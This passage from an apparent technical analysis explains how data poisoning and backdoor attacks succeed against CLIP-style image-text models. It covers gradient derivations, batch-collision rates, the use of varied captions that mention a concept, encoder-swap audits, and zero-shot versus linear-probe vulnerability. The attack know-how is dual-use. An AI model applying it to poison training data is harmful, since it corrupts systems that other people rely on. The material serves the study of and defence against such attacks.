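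The concentration on close competitors is thus a large part of why contrastive training works, so a designer can't just remove it. Its drawback is that the closest competitors are often images of the same kind, which the loss then pushes apart. The average similarity between two ImageNet photos of the same class was 0.456 at a temperature of 1 but only 0.093 at a temperature of 0.07. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) makes the same point about "false negatives", which are examples that the loss treats as wrong matches although they fit. For the attacked photo, the correct dog caption is a false negative.

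Clean training also pushes dog photos away from dog captions from other pairs. But it pulls each dog photo towards its own dog caption, which offsets most of the push in the direction that all dog captions share. A poisoned photo has no such pull in its own row.

Looser clusters may also make a single photo easier to move. According to Yang and colleagues, turning a cat photo into a "plane" means moving it away from the other cat images and toward the plane captions, which is harder the closer it starts to other cats. If a low temperature spreads the cat images out, each one should therefore be easier to move. This is an inference from two separate findings, and Wang and Liu's measurements may not carry over to CLIP. In *TeMo*, Duka, Schiele and colleagues (2026) point out that temperature in image-text training mainly affects the gap between the regions where images and texts lie, though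 their account of the push itself agrees with Wang and Liu's.

### When poisoned pairs meet in a batch

If two poisoned pairs land in the same batch, the loss treats each pair's basketball caption as a wrong match for the other pair's image. It then pushes the dog photo away from a caption the attacker wanted it to approach, which should weaken the attack.

The formula shows that the damage is limited. Suppose several captions in the batch are about basketball and have nearly the same embedding $v_b$, and let P be the sum of their probabilities. The pull towards one of them and the pushes from the rest partly cancel, and the net movement towards basketball is

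$$\frac{1-P}{\tau}$$

This net pull is never negative, so the poisoned pairs can't cancel one another out to the extent that their captions mean the same thing. In the batch of four, if the unrelated caption at 0.10 had also been about basketball, the net pull on the dog photo would have fallen by only about 5%. The pull cancels completely only when P reaches one, when the model already gives all the probability to basketball. The remaining force then separates the captions by their wording, for instance the one with a child in it from the one with an empty court.

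How often the pairs meet depends on the poison rate and the batch size. Given that a batch of N pairs contains one poisoned pair, and that M of the dataset's D pairs are poisoned, the chance that it contains at least one more is about

$$1 - \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(M-1)(N-1)}{D}\Big)$$

| Poisoned pairs | Dataset | Batch of 1,024 | Batch of 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 million | 0.07% | 2% |
| 300 | 3 million | 10% | 96% |
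| 2,300 | 2.3 million | 64% | nearly 100% |
| 300 | 400 million | 0.08% | 2% |

Over a 30-epoch run on CC3M with a batch size of 1,024, three poisoned pairs would almost certainly never share a batch. At CLIP's batch size of 32,768, about two of their 90 appearances would be in a batch with another poisoned pair. With 300 poisoned pairs at that batch size, each would share its batch with more than three others on average. If the same 300 pairs were scattered over a dataset as large as CLIP's, they would seldom share a batch, even at CLIP's batch size.

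Poisoned pairs that share a batch push against each other, but this doesn't seem to weaken the attack much in practice. *CleanCLIP* (2023) trained models on CC3M with 75, 300 and 1,500 pairs carrying a patch trigger. Going from 75 to 1,500 makes each poisoned pair share a batch with others about 20 times as often, yet the attack success rate rose from 95% to over 99%. More poisoned pairs also mean more pulls towards the target, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the push, but it does show that the push was too weak to cancel the benefit of the extra pairs.

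### Tests that vary the batch size

No published experiment appears to vary the batch size or the number of negatives in a poisoned image-text model while holding the rest of training constant. Carlini and Terzis varied the number of poisoned pairs and the sizes of the dataset, model and patch, but always used batches of 1,024. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022) tested different poison rates, image encoders and dataset sizes, and found that dataset size made no consistent difference at a fixed poison rate. The earlier conclusions about negatives in CLIP therefore rest only on the derivation.

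The nearest experiments concern contrastive training on images alone, where a true match is two altered copies of one image and the attacker adds a trigger to some images. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022) varied the batch size from 128 to 512 on CIFAR-10. Larger batches generally helped the attack, most of all for SimCLR, a training method that uses negatives, and less consistently for BYOL and SimSiam, which only pull matching copies together. The researchers suggest that having more matching pairs in a batch, and for SimCLR also more negatives, strengthens the association between the triggered images and the target class.

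Batch size had almost no effect on a later attack. In *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024), success against SimCLR on CIFAR-10 was 90.9%, 91.3% and 89.4% at batch sizes of 256, 512 and 1,024. The same trigger succeeded about 95% of the time against BYOL and 85% against SimSiam, neither of which uses negatives. This kind of backdoor can therefore form just from the loss pulling positive pairs together.

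The same paper also varied SimCLR's temperature, but the contents of two of its tables seem to have been swapped. If so, the attack's success rate rose from 90.9% at a temperature of 0.1 to 96.8% at 0.8. Concentrating the push less on hard negatives would then have helped the attack slightly, which doesn't support the idea that hard negatives drive it. But these attacks put a trigger on images that already belong to the target class. They involve no false caption, and no true description that the loss has to push the image away from, so the result is weak evidence about how useful the dog caption is to someone attacking CLIP.

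Varying the batch size also changes more than the number of negatives. The loss averages over the batch, so doubling the batch halves the weight of each pair in an update and halves the number of updates in an epoch. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) shows that this effect can be large even without in-batch negatives, in models that write short descriptions of code. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the average attack success rate fell from over 80% with one example per batch to under 5% with 32. The researchers attribute this to dilution, since clean examples interfere less with each poisoned update in small batches. An experiment on CLIP would have to separate this effect from that of the negatives, perhaps by keeping the batch fixed and leaving some of its captions out of the softmax.

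### Why the clean pairs do not undo it

A poisoned pair causes a large change in the weights, but it appears in few batches, and the same two networks train on millions of clean pairs in between. An argument in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) may explain why the clean pairs don't correct the error. Clean pairs about the same thing change the weights in similar directions, so their effects accumulate, and the model quickly learns what dogs look like, for example. A poisoned pair resembles none of them, and the change it makes has little in common with theirs. The clean pairs therefore don't reinforce that change, but presumably they don't reverse much of it either.

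The attacker chooses a dog photo or trigger patch that appears nowhere in the clean data, so no clean pair directly contradicts the false one. Clean pairs with other dog photos counteract the false pair only to the extent that the image encoder treats the photos alike. With enough capacity, the network can fit both the clean pairs and the false one by treating the poisoned photo as an exception.

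Yang and colleagues report that, at a poison rate of 0.01%, a single epoch was enough to make poisoned pairs inseparable from clean ones by the similarity of image and caption. This fits how the gradient behaves at a low temperature. It is near its maximum while the model scores the pair as a mismatch, and it fades once the model scores the pair as a match. After that, the poisoned pair produces almost no error, so the loss no longer distinguishes it from a clean one.

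Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, measured how much a CLIP model depends on having seen a particular pair. Their method compares two models, f, which trained on the pair, and g, which trained without it. For each model, they compute how well the image I and the text T match, relative to how well each matches unrelated test examples. With $s_f$ for similarity in model f, the alignment score is

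$$A_f(I,T) = s_f(I,T) - \underset{t}{\text{mean}}\; s_f(I,t) - \underset{i}{\text{mean}}\; s_f(i,T)$$

where t runs over texts and i over images that neither model trained on. The memorization score is the difference between the two models:

$$\text{CLIPMem}(I,T) = A_f(I,T) - A_g(I,T)$$

The subtraction matters because a high alignment score alone doesn't show that f learned the match from that pair. A photo of a dog with the caption "a dog" also scores well in g, which learned about dogs from other pairs, so the difference is small. A large difference means that f could have learned the match only from that pair.

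Training two models for every pair would take too much compute, so Wang and colleagues trained f on 5,000 pairs that they left out of g's training data. The data came from COCO, whose captions people wrote for the images, and the models trained for 100 epochs in batches of 128. In one run, they shuffled the captions among 500 of the 5,000 pairs. The shuffled pairs had an average memorization score of 0.586, against 0.440 for the pairs left intact. In a model trained with no shuffling, the average was 0.438, so the false captions hardly affected how the model learned the other pairs.

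That agrees with the derivation. A model that never saw a false pair has learned nothing that would match its image to its caption, so nearly all of the match in f has to come from the pair itself. Training on an intact pair raised its match less, because similar pairs had already raised it. The experiment doesn't show that this is specific to contrastive training, though. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary classifiers also memorize mislabelled examples most strongly, as expected if the gradients have the same form.

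Shuffled captions are also a milder test than an attack. Each of the 500 pairs teaches a different error, so none reinforces another, whereas an attacker repeats one error in different words. The model still learned them individually. Repetition over epochs doesn't seem to be essential either. Wang and colleagues also trained a model on YFCC data without repeating any pair, and the pairs with wrong or imprecise captions were again among those it memorized most.

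## How captions that merely mention a concept move the image encoder

An attacker who gives one photo many false captions needs those captions to move the photo's embedding in the same direction. In the published attacks, it was enough that the captions mentioned the target concept and that most of them fit it. The captions don't have to describe the same scene, or even describe the concept accurately.

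### What the captions have in common

Contrastive training has no fixed list of labels, so the attacker doesn't need to supply the label "basketball". A caption about a player, a ball and a crowd produces a vector that partly reflects all three, and any caption whose vector points partly towards basketball will pull the image's vector partly in that direction.

Carlini and Terzis relied on this when they collected captions. They searched the training data for every caption that contained the name of the target class and used whatever they found. For basketball, one result was "basketball point guard attempts a dunk against sports team". Another was "basketball hoop with no net on side of rural home", which describes a hoop and a house but no ball. The attack still worked, and their explanation is that most of the captions did fit the class. (Their other method was to copy the sentences used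 in the zero-shot test.)

A small calculation shows why the misleading details do little harm. Suppose the embedding of each caption c has a part b that all the basketball captions share and a remainder $r_c$ of its own, such as the point guard or the rural home:

$$v_c = b + r_c$$

If the remainders are unrelated to b and to one another, the similarity between any two of the captions is $\rho = b\cdot b$. The photo moves roughly along the average of its captions, and for n captions the squared length of that average is

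$$\Big|\frac{1}{n}\sum_c v_c\Big|^2 = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}$$

The first term comes from the shared part. The second comes from the remainders and shrinks as more captions are averaged. The table shows how much of the total comes from the shared part.

| Number of captions | Shared part, if ρ = 0.4 | Shared part, if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 3 | 67% | 25% |
| 35 | 96% | 80% |
| 300 | 99.5% | 97% |

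A few hundred captions, even loosely related ones, together pull the image encoder almost entirely in the direction they share. A caption about a hoop on a rural home adds a small pull towards houses, but no other caption repeats it. Even if a fifth of the captions had nothing to do with basketball, the average would keep four-fifths of the shared pull.

All captions resemble one another to some degree, so some of what two captions share has nothing to do with basketball. The push from the other captions in the batch points away from what captions generally have in common, so it should cancel most of that general similarity.

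The values of 0.4 and 0.1 are only illustrations, as Carlini and Terzis did not report how similar their captions' embeddings were. The shared part may be fairly weak. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* plotted the embeddings of a pretrained CLIP model and found that images separated quite well by class, while texts of different classes overlapped more.

The calculation also assumes that the text encoder has already learned the word. When training starts from scratch, the encoder's weights are random, and there is no reason for the embeddings of two captions about basketball to share a direction that represents basketball. The encoder must first learn that direction from the clean pairs, so the attacker depends on unpoisoned data to give the false captions their common meaning.

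### Word order matters little when CLIP matches text to images

Research on CLIP suggests that, at least for matching captions with images, the words in a caption matter far more than their arrangement. A caption about a basketball hoop may therefore end up close to one about a basketball, though the two might be far apart if the text encoder paid close attention to grammar.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested this with more than 50,000 cases. A bag of words is a list of the words in a text without their order. In one test, CLIP saw a picture of a horse eating grass and had to choose between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". It chose correctly in 63% of such cases, when guessing would give 50%. It scored 62% when the adjectives were swapped instead, as in "the black jacket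 and the blue sky" and "the blue jacket and the black sky".

CLIP was sensitive to word order to some extent. Given a correct caption and four scrambled versions of it, CLIP picked the correct one for 46% of images in one collection and 59% in another, against 20% by chance. But word order made little difference to its usual task of matching captions to images. When the researchers shuffled the words of every caption in two standard test collections, most of the four models they tested (CLIP and three others) did only slightly worse at this task than with the original captions.

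Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the model's insensitivity to word order to the contrastive loss and the training data. The other captions in a batch usually describe different things in different words, so recognising the words is enough to match the right caption to an image. A batch almost never contains two captions with the same words in a different order, so the model gains little from learning what the order means.

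Their remedy supports this explanation. They trained CLIP further with reordered copies of the true captions as extra negatives, and its score on relations such as the one between the horse and the grass rose from 63% to 81%. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Tejankar and colleagues, in which models trained on bags of words instead of captions did not do significantly worse at zero-shot classification.

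Later work corrected part of this account. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, asked whether CLIP's encoders lose the information about which adjective belongs to which noun, or only fail to use it. In artificial scenes with two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere, CLIP chose the right caption over one with the colours swapped 50% to 56% of the time, which is close to guessing.

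They then trained simple linear classifiers on the text embeddings alone to name the attribute of a given object. These were right 99% to 100% of the time, even for combinations absent from their training data. Accuracy on image embeddings was 95% to 99%. The researchers also trained a text encoder only to recognise which attributes a caption contained, without linking attributes to objects, and the same kind of classifier scored 85% on its embeddings. CLIP's text encoder therefore does record which object has which attribute.

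CLIP's image and text encoders both seem to record which attribute belongs to which object, but in different ways. When Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied the text embeddings by a single learned matrix, leaving both encoders unchanged, accuracy on one set of scenes rose from 58% to 95%. They suggest that CLIP's training never depended on these links, so nothing made the two encoders represent them the same way.

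The text encoder can therefore probably distinguish the caption about the hoop on the rural home from the one about the point guard's dunk. The difference is in the remainders $r_c$, so a photo with only one false caption would be pulled towards that caption's details as well as the concept. With many captions, the details average out. CLIP also makes little use of such details when it compares an image with a sentence, as the final test does.

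Neither study used poisoned data. Their finding that CLIP is insensitive to the arrangement of words also doesn't quite show that the word "basketball" adds the same thing to every caption. The studies make it plausible that merely mentioning a concept is enough to move the image encoder, and the poisoning experiments give more direct evidence.

Some methods of choosing training data also select captions by the words they contain. MetaCLIP, Meta's open reconstruction of how OpenAI collected CLIP's data, matches a caption to an entry in a long list of words and phrases if the caption contains that text, whatever the picture shows. The clean images captioned with the word "basketball" would then include hoops, courts and players as well as balls, so the text encoder learns a broad sense of the word even before any poisoning.

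### Sheep queries that return aeroplanes

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* tests more directly whether keywords are good enough to build an attack. The target is an image search engine, where a user types a description and CLIP returns the pictures with the closest embeddings. The attack aims to make descriptions of sheep return pictures of aeroplanes. As usual, each poisoned pair is an image with a caption about something else, but the test starts from the text.

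They took OpenAI's pretrained CLIP with a ViT-B/32 image encoder and trained it for another 10 epochs in batches of 128. In the basic version, the training data were Flickr30k, a set of captioned photos, and half of PASCAL, a set of 1,000 images in 20 classes with five captions per image. They added 125 pairs that matched sheep captions with aeroplane images, a poison rate of 0.08%. They tested on the other half of PASCAL, so none of the test queries or aeroplane images had been in the training data.

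After poisoning, 86.4% of the sheep queries had an aeroplane among the first five results, compared with 8.8% in the baseline, which used randomly chosen captions and a clean model. The queries had no fixed trigger word, and some mentioned lambs instead of sheep, so the model had evidently learned something about the concept and not just about particular sentences.

The researchers used PASCAL's class labels to choose the poisoned pairs. In a second version, they used Visual Genome, a collection of about 94,000 images in which short texts describe parts of each picture. Visual Genome has no class labels, so they assigned classes by searching the texts for keywords. A text with "sheep", "lamb" or "goat" counted as sheep, and one with "plane" or "jet" counted as aeroplane. They poisoned the model with pairs chosen this way and again tested it on PASCAL.

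| | Aeroplane ranked first | Aeroplane in first five | Average rank of first aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline for the keyword test | 6.4% | 17.6% | 35.1 |
| Pairs chosen by class label | 28.0% | 86.4% | 2.2 |
| Pairs chosen by keyword | 36.0% | 88.0% | 2.0 |

The keyword version did slightly better than the labelled one, although it counted goats as sheep and trained on a different collection. This doesn't show that keywords are better than labels, because the training data also differed in size and content. But the attack clearly still worked when captions were selected crudely by mention, and the false association carried over to images and captions from another source.

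The researchers also tried every pair of PASCAL classes, redirecting captions for one class to images of the other. For most pairs, the first image of the target class appeared at around rank 10 on average. The clear exception was "person", which was a harder target whatever the captions described.

To find out why, they looked at the training images and found many people in images with other labels. One picture labelled as a chair showed several people sitting together, and one labelled as a monitor showed a man with his laptop. The captions often described the people and left out the labelled object. The data therefore contained far more correct pairs about people than the labels suggested. The same number of poisoned pairs had to compete with more correct ones, which lowered the effective poison rate.

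That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, for instance by adding more poisoned pairs in proportion. The scoring may also have contributed. If a sheep query returned a picture of the people on the chairs, the attack had in a sense succeeded, but the test would count a miss because the picture was labelled "chair".

If the researchers' explanation is right, captions that mention people in passing can strengthen the correct association as well as a false one, and here they made the false one harder to learn.

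### Two ways to fit a false pair

Poisoning an ordinary classifier is simpler in one respect, because the labels are fixed. To fit a dog photo mislabelled "basketball", the network has to change how it classifies that photo. In contrastive training, the model can reduce the loss by moving the photo's embedding towards the caption's, moving the caption's embedding towards the photo's, or doing some of both.

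Carlini and Terzis point out that an attacker who wants to corrupt the image encoder needs the photo's embedding to move toward the caption's. If the model just learns to match one odd sentence with one dog photo by moving the sentence's embedding, the photo's embedding still represents a dog. The embedding of "a photo of a basketball" hasn't moved either, so the photo is no closer to it.

For a single pair, the loss gives the photo's embedding $u$ and the caption's embedding $v$ gradients of equal size. This is because the derivative of their similarity $u\cdot v$ is $v$ with respect to $u$ and $u$ with respect to $v$, and both vectors have length one.

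Carlini and Terzis's solution is a varied set of captions. The model could adjust every caption in the set, they argue, but changing the one image is simpler. The earlier model of the captions makes it possible to put rough numbers on this. Suppose training goes once through n poisoned pairs, all with the same photo but each with a different caption, and each pair moves its two embeddings by a small step. The table counts how much closer the photo comes to any one of its captions c, in units of that step. The caption's own movement contributes 1, because only one pair contains it. The photo moves n times, and its movement contributes

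$$\sum_{c'} v_{c'}\cdot v_c = 1 + (n-1)\rho$$

| Captions paired with the photo | Gain from moving the photo | Gain from moving the caption |
|---|---|---|
| One caption, once | 1 | 1 |
| The same caption 35 times | 35 | 35 |
| 35 different captions, ρ = 0.4 | 14.6 | 1 |
| 35 different captions, ρ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 1 |

Repeating one caption strengthens the photo's movement toward the caption and the caption's movement toward the photo equally. Using different captions that mention basketball moves the photo more than any one caption, because every pair pulls the photo in a partly shared direction, while each caption gets only the small pull from its own pair. The photo also moves closer to basketball sentences that were not in the set, including those that a user writes later.

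This treats each embedding as if it could move alone, but all the captions go through one text encoder. A change that moves one sentence about basketball will probably move others, so the model could learn to shift everything that mentions basketball towards the dog photo. Having many captions wouldn't prevent this, since the same change would reduce the loss for all of them.

The clean data probably keeps the attacker's captions from moving towards the dog photo. Every true pair about basketball pulls the word back towards real pictures of basketball. The captions have an even closer tie, because Carlini and Terzis copied them from the training data, where each also appears beside its original picture. Moving such a caption towards the dog photo would make that true pair fit worse. The dog photo has no true caption in the training data to hold it back.

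Carlini and Terzis ran no experiment comparing varied captions with a single repeated one, so the case for variety rests on argument. They did measure effects in the image encoder. The similarity of 0.78 between unrelated photos with the trigger patch was computed from image embeddings alone. In targeted poisoning, the attack also succeeded with a linear probe exactly when it succeeded in zero-shot classification. The probe doesn't use the text encoder, so the image embeddings had moved in the models where the attack succeeded.

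### Freezing one encoder

Freezing one encoder during training is one way to find out what the other can contribute. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* does this with the attack that redirects sheep queries to aeroplanes, comparing models trained with the text encoder frozen, with the image encoder frozen and with both free. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Encoders that could learn | Aeroplane ranked first | Aeroplane in first five | Average rank of first aeroplane |
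|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20.8% | 86.1% | 2.4 |
| Image encoder only | 13.0% | 83.4% | 2.8 |
| Text encoder only | 25.1% | 75.4% | 3.8 |
| Neither | 0% | 0.3% | 83.6 |

Either encoder could learn the false association by itself. Training only the image encoder gave a better average rank, while training only the text encoder put an aeroplane first more often. A single run on COCO showed the same pattern. Training only the image encoder placed the first image of the target class at rank 17.6 on average, and an image of that class ranked first for 0.8% of queries. Training only the text encoder gave an average rank of 23.2 and a first-place rate of 3.2%.

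These runs show what each encoder can do alone, but not which one is more responsible for the poisoning when both can change. The researchers tried to find out by measuring how far each encoder's embeddings differed between clean and poisoned models, but their results conflict. The image embeddings differed more in one comparison and in a follow-up with one caption per image. In another comparison, repeated five times, the text embeddings differed more, with an average cosine distance of 0.103, against 0.094 for the image embeddings.

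The attack is also more balanced than the one on a single dog photo. It pairs many sheep captions with many aeroplane images, so no single caption or image receives all the pulls. Because the test is a search, the attack works equally well whether sheep sentences shift towards aeroplane images or the images shift towards the sentences.

### Swapping the encoders after training

A more direct test is to train both encoders and then separate them. Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) did this in *Beyond Native Success* as part of DIFE (Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation), their audit of backdoored CLIP models. They reproduced several published attacks, including the backdoor of Carlini and Terzis, and combined the encoders of each poisoned model with those of a clean one.

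Poisoned and clean encoders can be paired because all the models started from the same OpenAI weights. If the attack still works with the poisoned image encoder and a clean text encoder, the backdoor is in the image encoder. The test used the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so a model without a backdoor should give the attacker's answer about 10% of the time.

The table also includes BadTextTower, an attack that Xiang and colleagues designed. The attacker changes the text encoder's weights directly, so that a query with a trigger word behaves like a query for another class. BadTextTower uses a different measure of success, on which a clean model scores close to zero.

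| Image encoder | Text encoder | Patch backdoor from poisoned pairs | BadTextTower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 9.91% | 0.1% |
| Poisoned | Clean | 99.99% | 0.1% |
| Clean | Poisoned | 9.94% | 99.1% |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | 100% | 99.1% |

For the patch backdoor, the poisoned image encoder was enough. The poisoned text encoder added practically nothing, and its success rate of 9.94% is chance level. BadTextTower shows that the method can detect a backdoor in the text encoder, which makes the negative result for the patch more convincing.

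Two other attacks with image triggers gave nearly the same result, with success rates above 99.9% for the poisoned image encoder alone and just under 10% for the text encoder alone. The image encoder accounted for the whole effect even in the one where the trigger had been designed to match the target text and training had again used both images and captions.

However, this result follows partly from how backdoors work. A clean image encoder has not learned to respond to the patch on an image, so it places a patched dog among dogs and a patched car among cars. To make all of these match "airplane", the text encoder would have to move the text for "airplane" close to every kind of picture, which would ruin ordinary classification. A backdoor that responds to a patch on any image therefore practically has to be in the image encoder.

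Targeted poisoning can more easily succeed by changing the text encoder instead of the image encoder, because the text encoder only has to bring basketball sentences closer to one photo. Xiang and colleagues did not run the swap on targeted attacks, so the best evidence there is still the linear probe, which failed on the chosen photo whenever zero-shot classification did. They also did not compare different sets of captions, so the swap shows where the backdoor was but not whether varied captions put it there.

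Xiang and colleagues also examined *ToxicTextCLIP*, the attack with specially composed captions, and found no clear effect in either encoder. They conclude that poisoning through captions doesn't by itself give an attacker control of the text encoder. But their copy of the attack was weak, so there was little effect to find. In its own test, it brought the target into the first five results only 7.5% of the time, or 21.5% with the best settings they found.

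### Why false captions can also affect the text encoder

The swap results seem to conflict with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP memorizes its training data more in the text encoder than in the image encoder. Pairs with wrong captions were also the most memorized, which might suggest that the model handles false captions mainly by changing the text encoder.

The evidence that the text encoder memorizes more is fairly weak. In one place the paper gives average scores of 0.209 for the text encoder and 0.168 for the image encoder, but in another it gives 0.209 for the image encoder. The scores are also hard to compare. They depend on how similarly an encoder treats different versions of the same input, and the versions were crops of one picture for the image encoder but five separately written captions for the text encoder. Finally, the comparison covered all the pairs under study,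 most of which had correct captions.

The text encoder could memorize more in general without contradicting the swaps. When Wang and colleagues shuffled captions, each affected image got one wrong caption and each caption went to one wrong image. This is the case in the first row of the earlier table, where moving the image and moving the caption help equally. Nothing in the data favours the image encoder, and a model can fit such a pair by learning that a particular sentence goes with a particular picture.

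An attacker's pairs combine the same photo or patch with many different captions. The pairs share only that photo or patch and the target concept, and clean pairs keep the concept's embedding in place.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues slightly supports the idea that variety matters. They trained one model with a single caption per image and another with five, each used equally often. With five captions, the average memorization score fell from 0.438 to 0.423, and linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 63.1% to 64.9%. The model seems to have relied a little less on the exact sentence and learned slightly better image embeddings. These captions were true, and the differences are small, but an attacker who varies the wording would benefit from the same tendency.

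## Why zero-shot classification exposes the false association

Carlini and Terzis point out that an attacker who poisons CLIP can only move the image's embedding and hope that the classifier built on top of it misclassifies the image. A zero-shot classifier is likely to do so, because the user builds it from sentences much like the attacker's captions.

### From class names to class vectors

CLIP's zero-shot classifier for ImageNet uses 80 prompt templates. For the class "basketball", the program inserts the class name into each template, giving sentences such as "a photo of a basketball" and "a toy basketball". The text encoder turns the 80 sentences into 80 embeddings. The program averages them and rescales the average to length one to get the class vector $w_c$. It does the same for the other 999 classes and stores the vectors. To classify an image with embedding $u$, it computes the similarity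 $u\cdot w_c$ for every class and picks the class with the highest value.

A user who wants probabilities can apply the same softmax as in training. Niu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BDetCLIP*, a paper on detecting triggered images, give the formula for a single template. With class vectors it reads

$$p(c\mid u)=\frac{\exp(u\cdot w_c/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(u\cdot w_k/\tau)}$$

Zero-shot classification works like one row of the training table, with class vectors in place of the batch's captions. During training, the model learned to pick a basketball caption for the poisoned dog photo out of 1,024 captions. The user now has it pick among 1,000 class vectors, one of which comes from sentences about basketballs. The two tasks are so alike that a false match learned in the first becomes a false label in the second without further training. The classifier is given no labelled images, so there are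 none to correct the error.

Averaging the prompt templates also helps the attacker a little. The average keeps what the 80 sentences share, mainly the class name, and loses most of what differs, such as whether the ball is a toy. Similarly, training on many false captions moves the photo's embedding toward what those captions share. Both depend on how the text encoder represents the word "basketball", so the captions and prompts can match well even if no caption resembles any prompt.

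### How far the photo has to turn

Suppose a dog photo has a similarity of 0.27 to the "dog" class vector and 0.12 to the "basketball" class vector. At CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, the softmax makes "dog" more than three million times as likely as "basketball".

Now add a multiple $t$ of the basketball vector to the photo's embedding. Before rescaling, the similarity to basketball rises by $t$. The similarity to dog rises too, by $0.6t$, because the class vectors point partly the same way. The classes tie when

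$$0.12+t=0.27+0.6t,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\frac{0.27-0.12}{1-0.6}=0.375$$

Rescaling the embedding to length one multiplies both similarities by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the tie. The table shows the points along the way, assuming these are the only two classes.

| Basketball vector added | Turn of the photo's embedding | Similarity to dog | Similarity to basketball | Probability of "basketball" |
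|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0.27 | 0.12 | almost 0 |
| 0.2 | 11° | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.1% |
| 0.375 | 20° | 0.45 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 25° | 0.49 | 0.53 | 98.6% |

Turning the photo's vector by about 20 degrees reduces odds of three million to one in favor of the right answer to even, and another five degrees makes the model nearly certain of the wrong answer. The original odds were so high only because the low temperature magnifies small differences in similarity. The photo's vector started 74 degrees from the dog vector and 83 degrees from the basketball vector, so it was not close to either.

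If the photo's embedding moves equally towards basketball and away from dog, the classes tie after about 10 degrees. This is a shorter path than moving straight towards basketball, which also brings the photo closer to dog. The contrastive loss moves the embedding along the shorter path when a dog caption in the batch accounts for most of the repulsion.

With a thousand classes, the photo's similarity to "basketball" must also exceed its similarity to the other 998. Adding the basketball vector raises the similarity to "basketball" more than to any other class, so a large enough step always makes it the top class. With a smaller step, the classifier may label the photo "volleyball" if that class started out ahead of "basketball".

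The patch backdoor turned images further than this. In Carlini and Terzis's model, two ordinary photos had a similarity of about 0.1 (84 degrees apart), and adding the patch to both raised it to 0.78 (39 degrees). Each photo must therefore have turned by at least 23 degrees on average. Yet the attack succeeded only half the time at this poison rate, because even a large turn works only if it leaves the image closer to the target's class vector than to any other.

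### The same embeddings under a linear probe

A linear probe also multiplies the image embedding by one vector per class and picks the highest score, usually after adding a constant for each class. The difference is that it learns these vectors from labelled images. If poisoning shifts an embedding by $\delta$, the shift changes basketball's lead over dog by

$$\delta\cdot(w_{\text{ball}}-w_{\text{dog}})\ \text{ in zero-shot use},\qquad \delta\cdot(q_{\text{ball}}-q_{\text{dog}})\ \text{ in a linear probe}$$

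where $w$ stands for class vectors from the text encoder and $q$ for vectors learned from images. The attacker's captions pull the embedding towards the text vectors, so the first change is large whenever the attack works. The second is large only if the shift also makes the image look more like a basketball to a classifier that learned from photos.

Carlini and Terzis tested both zero-shot classification and linear probes, training the probes on 50,000 random ImageNet images. In targeted poisoning, either both methods were vulnerable or neither was. In the backdoor experiments, zero-shot classification could be vulnerable when the linear probe was not. They had no explanation for this difference and left the question for future work.

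For a larger comparison, *BadCLIP++* further trained OpenAI's pretrained ResNet-50 model on 500,000 pairs, including 1,500 poisoned with "banana" as the target. The table gives attack success rates on ImageNet for six of the paper's triggers.

| Trigger | Zero-shot | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 97.0% | 0.19% |
| Faint overlay | 99.6% | 0.01% |
| Slight warping | 98.4% | 0.00% |
| Periodic pattern | 89.5% | 0.00% |
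| Optimised trigger, earlier method | 98.8% | 76.0% |
| Optimised trigger, *BadCLIP++* | 99.99% | 87.4% |

For the four simple triggers, the backdoor worked on nearly every image in zero-shot use and practically never with the probe. For comparison, random guessing among a thousand classes would produce "banana" 0.1% of the time. A slightly too weak backdoor can't explain the probe's result, because the zero-shot success rates were already close to their maximum.

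The probe can misclassify triggered images even when the attack's success rate is low, because that rate counts only images assigned to the attacker's target class. Results on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, suggest that this may have happened. The probe misclassified 41% of the ordinary images but 87% of those with the patch. The patch still dominated the embedding, but the probe had no banana class, so it assigned 62% of the patched images to one arbitrary digit.

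### Why the probe may miss a backdoor

One possible explanation is that triggered images lie close to the target's captions but far from real pictures of the target. Huang and colleagues found that triggered images form their own cluster, away from the clean data. Zero-shot classification compares images only with captions, so an image close enough to the banana captions is labeled a banana. A linear probe learns boundaries between groups of real photos, and its training doesn't determine how it should classify images in a region with no such photos.

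The patch may also shift embeddings in a direction in which clean images hardly differ. The text encoder's class vectors can still differ in that direction, so the shift can change the zero-shot prediction. A probe trained only on clean images would learn little or no weight for that direction, so the shift would hardly affect its prediction. Targeted poisoning, by contrast, adds no new visual feature, and the encoder might move the dog photo using features that real basketball photos share. A probe would then make the same mistake as the zero-shot classifier. All of this is conjecture, since no experiment appears to have measured these directions.

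The optimised triggers offer some support. A plot in *BadCLIP++* shows that its triggered images are closer to clean banana images than the earlier method's are, and they also fooled the probe more often. *BadCLIP++* also tested simple triggers on three models trained with losses that supplement or replace CLIP's. The patch fooled linear probes on these models 31% to 51% of the time, compared with 0.05% for a CLIP vision transformer, so the gap between zero-shot classification and linear probing is not common to all image-text models.

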